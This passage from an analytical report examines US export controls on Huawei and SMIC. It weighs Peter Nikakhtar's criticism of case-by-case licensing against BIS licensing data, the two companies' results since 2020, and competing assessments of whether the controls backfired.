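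Nikakhtar's criticism is about how license applications are reviewed. In 2022 she argued that reviewing a listed company's applications case by case removes the punitive effect of listing it, because the company then fares no worse than one that has done nothing wrong. In 2023 she named Huawei and SMIC among the companies treated this way. Her objection is largely fair for SMIC, because the terms of its listing were mild. But she left out that both companies faced a presumption of denial for some items.

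She was more specific about Huawei in the 2024 interview. She said that about 18 months after the listing, the administration had changed to case-by-case review, which had historically led to approval more than 90 percent of the time. The listing was in May 2019, so that would place the change around November 2020, when Donald Trump was still president, and she was criticizing a decision of the administration in which she served. She probably meant the August 2020 rule, which BIS issued 15 months after the listing, because she dated the change to that month in footnotes to both of her 2022 statements. In the interview she may have been rounding, or thinking of when companies began to receive licenses.

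The change was also narrower than she suggested. The same footnotes describe case-by-case review as covering "most exports" to Huawei, but the August text limited it to foreign-made items for telecoms products below the 5G level. Officials may have been more generous in practice than the text required, though confirming that would take the licensing record.

The August rule also widened the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, so Nikakhtar has praised one part of it and condemned another, without pointing out that BIS adopted them together. She told ChinaTalk that it was "really disappointing" to see Trump's cabinet members fighting all the time, and that they often disagreed about goals as well as methods. In Export Compliance Daily's account, she did not connect these quarrels to Huawei, but they are one possible reason the rule both tightened and loosened the controls.

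She has said little about the April rule. In her 2022 and 2023 testimony, she mentioned military end users only in passing, for example as buyers to whom Chinese companies divert American goods. The rule has a broad scope and a presumption of denial, both of which she recommends elsewhere, so she would probably approve of it.

### Replies from Harrell and Schneider

Nikakhtar said on the podcast that the Dutch, whom the Biden administration was pressing to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, were asking whether all the big American rules had "massive circumvention potential". The other guest, Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in Biden's White House, agreed that allies notice when Washington announces tough rules and then creates many loopholes. He said this made it harder to persuade them to impose controls that would cost their own companies revenue.

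Harrell had served in the rival administration, which gives his agreement some weight. But he agreed only that loopholes discourage allies, not that BIS should refuse nearly everything. The Dutch example complicates Nikakhtar's 2022 account, in which allies quietly followed the American lead on Huawei. Allies seem less willing to follow when they doubt that the American rules will work.

Nikakhtar argued that the United States should not trade with China at all. She estimated that total decoupling would cost 5 percent of gross domestic product in the short run, followed by "enormous gains". Five percent of GDP was nearly $1.5 trillion in 2024. Schneider questioned her estimate of the cost. In 2022 Nikakhtar had put the short-run cost of moving supply chains out of China at about 1 percent, with substantial gains after three to five years. The estimates may differ because ending all trade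 goes further than moving supply chains. She cited no study for the lower figure, and Export Compliance Daily reported none for the higher one.

Nikakhtar replied that there was "hysteria" about even a gradual move away from China, and that in 2005, before China became such a large manufacturer, she could get everything she needed. Schneider said he would not want to go back to living in 2005 and hoped to keep at least some of the benefits of selling to Chinese consumers and buying cheap imports.

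Schneider's argument was stronger. Americans lived well enough with fewer Chinese goods in 2005, but that does not show what it would cost to give them up now, after companies have spent two decades building their supply chains around China. Nikakhtar herself testified in 2022 that recreating the chip industry's supply chains outside China and Taiwan would take 10 to 20 years or more, which is hard to reconcile with gains after three to five years. These doubts do not apply to her narrower complaint about Huawei and SMIC, because the United States could refuse licenses for both companies without ending its trade with China.

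## What licensing data and company results show

When Nikakhtar testified to Congress in 2023, she presented the bureau's licensing totals for all countries and called the small number of denials "extremely problematic". The table below gives her figures for three fiscal years, each ending on 30 September. The last column is calculated from those figures and excludes returned applications.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Denials as a share of decided cases |
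|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34,207 | 29,327 (85.7%) | 4,561 (13.3%) | 319 (0.9%) | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 37,895 | 32,687 (86.3%) | 4,754 (12.5%) | 454 (1.2%) | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 41,446 | 35,630 (86.0%) | 5,109 (12.3%) | 707 (1.7%) | 1.9% |

Denials rose by 42 percent between 2019 and 2020, while applications rose by 11 percent. BIS therefore denied a somewhat larger share of applications in 2020, under Hull, than in 2019, when Nikakhtar was in charge for some months, but it still approved nearly every case it decided.

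These totals are of little use for judging licensing to China. About 12,400 of the 2020 applications were for military items that the government had transferred from the U.S. Munitions List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise*. US law has prohibited arms sales to China since 1989, so few if any of those applications can have been for Chinese buyers. *BIS Best Data Practices*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that China accounted for about 12 percent of applications in fiscal 2022 but 61 percent of their value. The 2020 totals also cover little of the period under the new rules. Fiscal 2020 ended three months after the military end-user rule took effect and six weeks after the second Huawei rule, and SMIC was listed in the next fiscal year. Nikakhtar complained that BIS's published data were too general to measure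 its licensing policy.

The approval rate for China alone depends heavily on how one counts returned applications. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) left them out and gave a rate of 94 percent for 2020. CSET found that including them lowered the average rate for 2018 to 2022 from 93 percent to 73 percent. A return can mean that the applicant made a mistake or never needed a license. It can also amount to a refusal, because some exporters never refile, though Nikakhtar says that others ship after a return. It is hard to call approval near-automatic when more than a quarter of applications ended without a license, but the published totals don't show how many of those sales the government actually stopped.

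Approval rates also exclude sales that never needed an application. In 2020, $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved technologies on the bureau's control list, and 97.9 percent of that trade went without a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). That share supports Nikakhtar's case for wider controls better than the low denial rate does.

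### Approvals for listed companies

Data on Chinese companies on the Entity List are a closer test of the 2020 rules. From 2018 to 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 2,641 license applications involving these companies, worth about $335 billion, according to its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). It denied, revoked or returned another 1,293, worth $545 billion. The approved applications made up two thirds of the total number but only 38 percent of the total value.

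Applications involving listed Chinese companies rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the increase to the growth of the list and the size of Huawei and SMIC. Approvals in 2021 were worth $222 billion, about two thirds of the value approved over the whole period.

More detailed licensing data came out in October 2021, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release it at the request of McCaul, then the committee's senior Republican. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC* (2021) gives the results for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, and the Congressional Research Service reported the same figures for approvals and returns.

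| Outcome | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) |

BIS approved 91 percent of the SMIC applications. The rate for Huawei is usually given as 69 percent, but it is slightly uncertain because BIS reported 169 applications and the outcomes add up to 163. The rate is 69 percent of the smaller total and 67 percent of the larger. Huawei's two denied applications were together worth exactly two dollars more than SMIC's one, so one denied application probably named both companies.

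Senator Rubio blamed President Biden for the approvals, though the period began ten weeks before Biden took office. The Commerce Department told Reuters that it was following policies inherited from the Trump administration. *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021) also reports that the Trump administration had approved $87 billion of licenses for Huawei after the 2019 listing.

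The record partly supports Nikakhtar's complaint about lenient review. The August 2020 text allowed case-by-case review of Huawei applications only for certain foreign-made items below the 5G level, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied just two applications outright. In 2024, BIS said both Huawei and SMIC applications were subject to case-by-case review under the 2019–2020 policies, without mentioning that limit. But exporters mostly apply for sales they expect BIS to allow, and some of the 48 returned applications may have been refusals. The data also don't separate 4G products from the rest, so they don't show whether officials departed from the text. Nikakhtar's estimate that case-by-case review leads to approval more than 90 percent of the time matches the approval rate for SMIC but not for Huawei.

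Most approvals were for lightly controlled goods. Of the 113 approvals for Huawei, 80 covered items that needed a license only because the buyer was on the Entity List, as did 121 of the 188 for SMIC. Another 25 Huawei and 28 SMIC approvals covered items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons and that normally go to China without a license. The remaining approvals, 8 for Huawei and 39 for SMIC, covered more sensitive goods. Of those 39, 26 were in the materials processing class. Lightly controlled items are not necessarily harmless, however, and BIS noted that nearly half of them were semiconductors.

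### Why an approved value is not a shipped value

An export license permits a sale but does not show that one took place. Licenses generally last four years, and applicants estimate in advance how much they will want to ship. The Commerce Department told Reuters that exporters use about half of all licenses.

The listed company does not always receive the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) notes that a license may be necessary when a listed company is only an intermediary. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei increased the totals further. An American company that sells test equipment to a foreign factory needs a license if it knows that the factory's products will go into Huawei phones, even though Huawei will never own the equipment. The rule also covered ordinary foreign-made goods, and BIS has approved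 Huawei applications for office furniture and exercise equipment.

The approved values are implausibly large as a measure of goods actually delivered in the months when the licenses were approved. The $61.4 billion approved for Huawei in under six months is about half the value of all US exports to China in 2020. The $41.9 billion approved for SMIC is more than three years of the company's revenue at its record 2026 pace.

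Nikakhtar has warned that some approved values may also be too low. An exporter might declare controlled software at one dollar, she said, when it ships inside a much more valuable computer that needs no license. She did not estimate how often this happens.

### Huawei and SMIC since 2020

The 2020 rules cut Huawei off from the most advanced chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, but some American suppliers could still sell to it. Qualcomm and Intel announced in November 2020 that they had received licenses for a limited range of products, including 4G chips for phones. The government revoked those licenses in May 2024, and a Microsoft license for Windows on Huawei laptops expired in March 2025. These details come from *Backfire* (Balbontin 2025), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. *Backfire* describes the period between the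 2019 listing and August 2020 as limited breathing room for Huawei, which is further evidence that the 2019 listing alone did not cause the collapse of its phone business.

Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, the first full year under the tighter rules, although the sale of Honor explains part of the drop. Revenue recovered to $124 billion by 2024. In the first half of 2026 it rose 9.6 percent to 467.8 billion yuan ($69.6 billion), but profit fell 36 percent. Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributed the lower profit mainly to research spending, which took up about 26 percent of revenue, and rising component costs. Huawei's phone shipments grew in the third quarter even though the Chinese market shrank by 15.4 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter*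 (2026).

SMIC helped revive Huawei's phone business by making the 7-nanometer chip in the Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale in 2023. The chip was more advanced than the 10-nanometer threshold in SMIC's Entity List entry. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told McCaul's committee in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken US export controls by making such chips with American equipment, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. SMIC had bought the equipment before BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) blamed the narrow wording of the 2020 listing. The chip is good evidence that restricting only the tools for the most advanced chips did not keep SMIC from passing the 10-nanometer threshold, but it does not show how many such chips SMIC could make, or at what cost.

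SMIC's sales have kept growing. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent coming from customers in China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, says revenue rose 33.9 percent from a year earlier and SMIC used 97.3 percent of its factory capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the growth to stronger demand for AI-related products such as specialty memory and controller chips. These products do not generally need the most advanced manufacturing, so SMIC's sales are a poor measure of its progress beyond 7 nanometers.

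### Did the controls backfire?

Balbontin argues that the controls strengthened Huawei and hurt American companies. By his conservative estimate, American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Huawei developed its own operating system, which now has nearly a billion users, and said that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components. Its share of the global telecom equipment market rose by two percentage points between 2018 and 2024. Balbontin gives the 2024 share as 34 percent in one place and 31 percent in another, but reports the same rise in both.

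The controls cost American companies sales, which counts against Nikakhtar's view that they can readily replace their Chinese customers. It is less clear that the controls made Huawei more innovative. Balbontin also writes that Huawei had been preparing for American restrictions since 2012 and received substantial support from the Chinese government, so it would probably have developed some of these products anyway. The controls may also have slowed Huawei's progress in phones or the most advanced chips, even though its share of the telecom equipment market grew.

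David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in testimony to the Senate banking committee. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he measured success by computing power for AI. He said the leading chips from the American company Nvidia were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. He answered the argument that controls only push China toward self-sufficiency by saying that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

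Huawei's output understates the computing power available to China, because Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad and, by one estimate Feith cited, smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's total. According to Feith, though, executives at several Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, have said publicly that a lack of advanced chips is their main constraint. Those statements are consistent with his production figures.

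Balbontin and Feith could both be largely right, because a company can prosper by selling phones and telecom equipment at home and still lag badly in AI chips. Feith has the better evidence on whether the controls restrict China's most advanced computing, which his figures measure directly. Balbontin is more persuasive on what the controls cost American suppliers.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of one 2020 rule. BIS replaced the first Huawei rule before the foundries' grace period ended, so that rule hardly operated alone. Huawei was already on the Entity List, and it sold Honor in the same months that it lost its foreign chip supply. In October 2022 BIS restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China, and it tightened those controls a year later. Any AI chip shortage in 2026 reflects these later rules as well. Feith's clearest example of success is China's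 lack of extreme ultraviolet machines, which he credits to American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019. When BIS listed SMIC, it adopted a presumption of denial for license applications covering the same technology, but the coordination with the Netherlands was already under way.

### What became of the 2020 instruments

Of the 2020 controls, the foreign direct product rule has had the most lasting influence. In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to advanced computing chips for China as a whole. The MATCH Act, a bill before the Senate in June 2026, would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States could use its authority over foreign-made products that rely on American technology.

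BIS tightened the controls on Huawei in the first half of 2024 by revoking eight licenses, including those of Qualcomm and Intel. It had loosened them in September 2022, when it gave companies permanent permission to work with Huawei on international technical standards. That permission went beyond the narrow one BIS had kept in August 2020 for sharing security information.

The 10-nanometer threshold for SMIC mattered much less after the 2022 controls. By 2024 BIS was reviewing SMIC applications under China-wide rules that covered advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, roughly the threshold McCaul and Rubio had wanted in 2020.

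BIS has had more trouble with affiliates. In 2020 it had to list Huawei's affiliates by name. Its Affiliates Rule of 2025 would have automatically covered any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by a listed party, a higher threshold than the 25 percent Nikakhtar proposed. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, so a restricted company can again buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed.

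On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that companies need a license to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Like the second Huawei rule, this guidance depends on who the buyer is and not only on where the goods go. Feith warned that Chinese companies might still be able to order advanced chips from foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. In 2020 BIS had closed that route only for Huawei.
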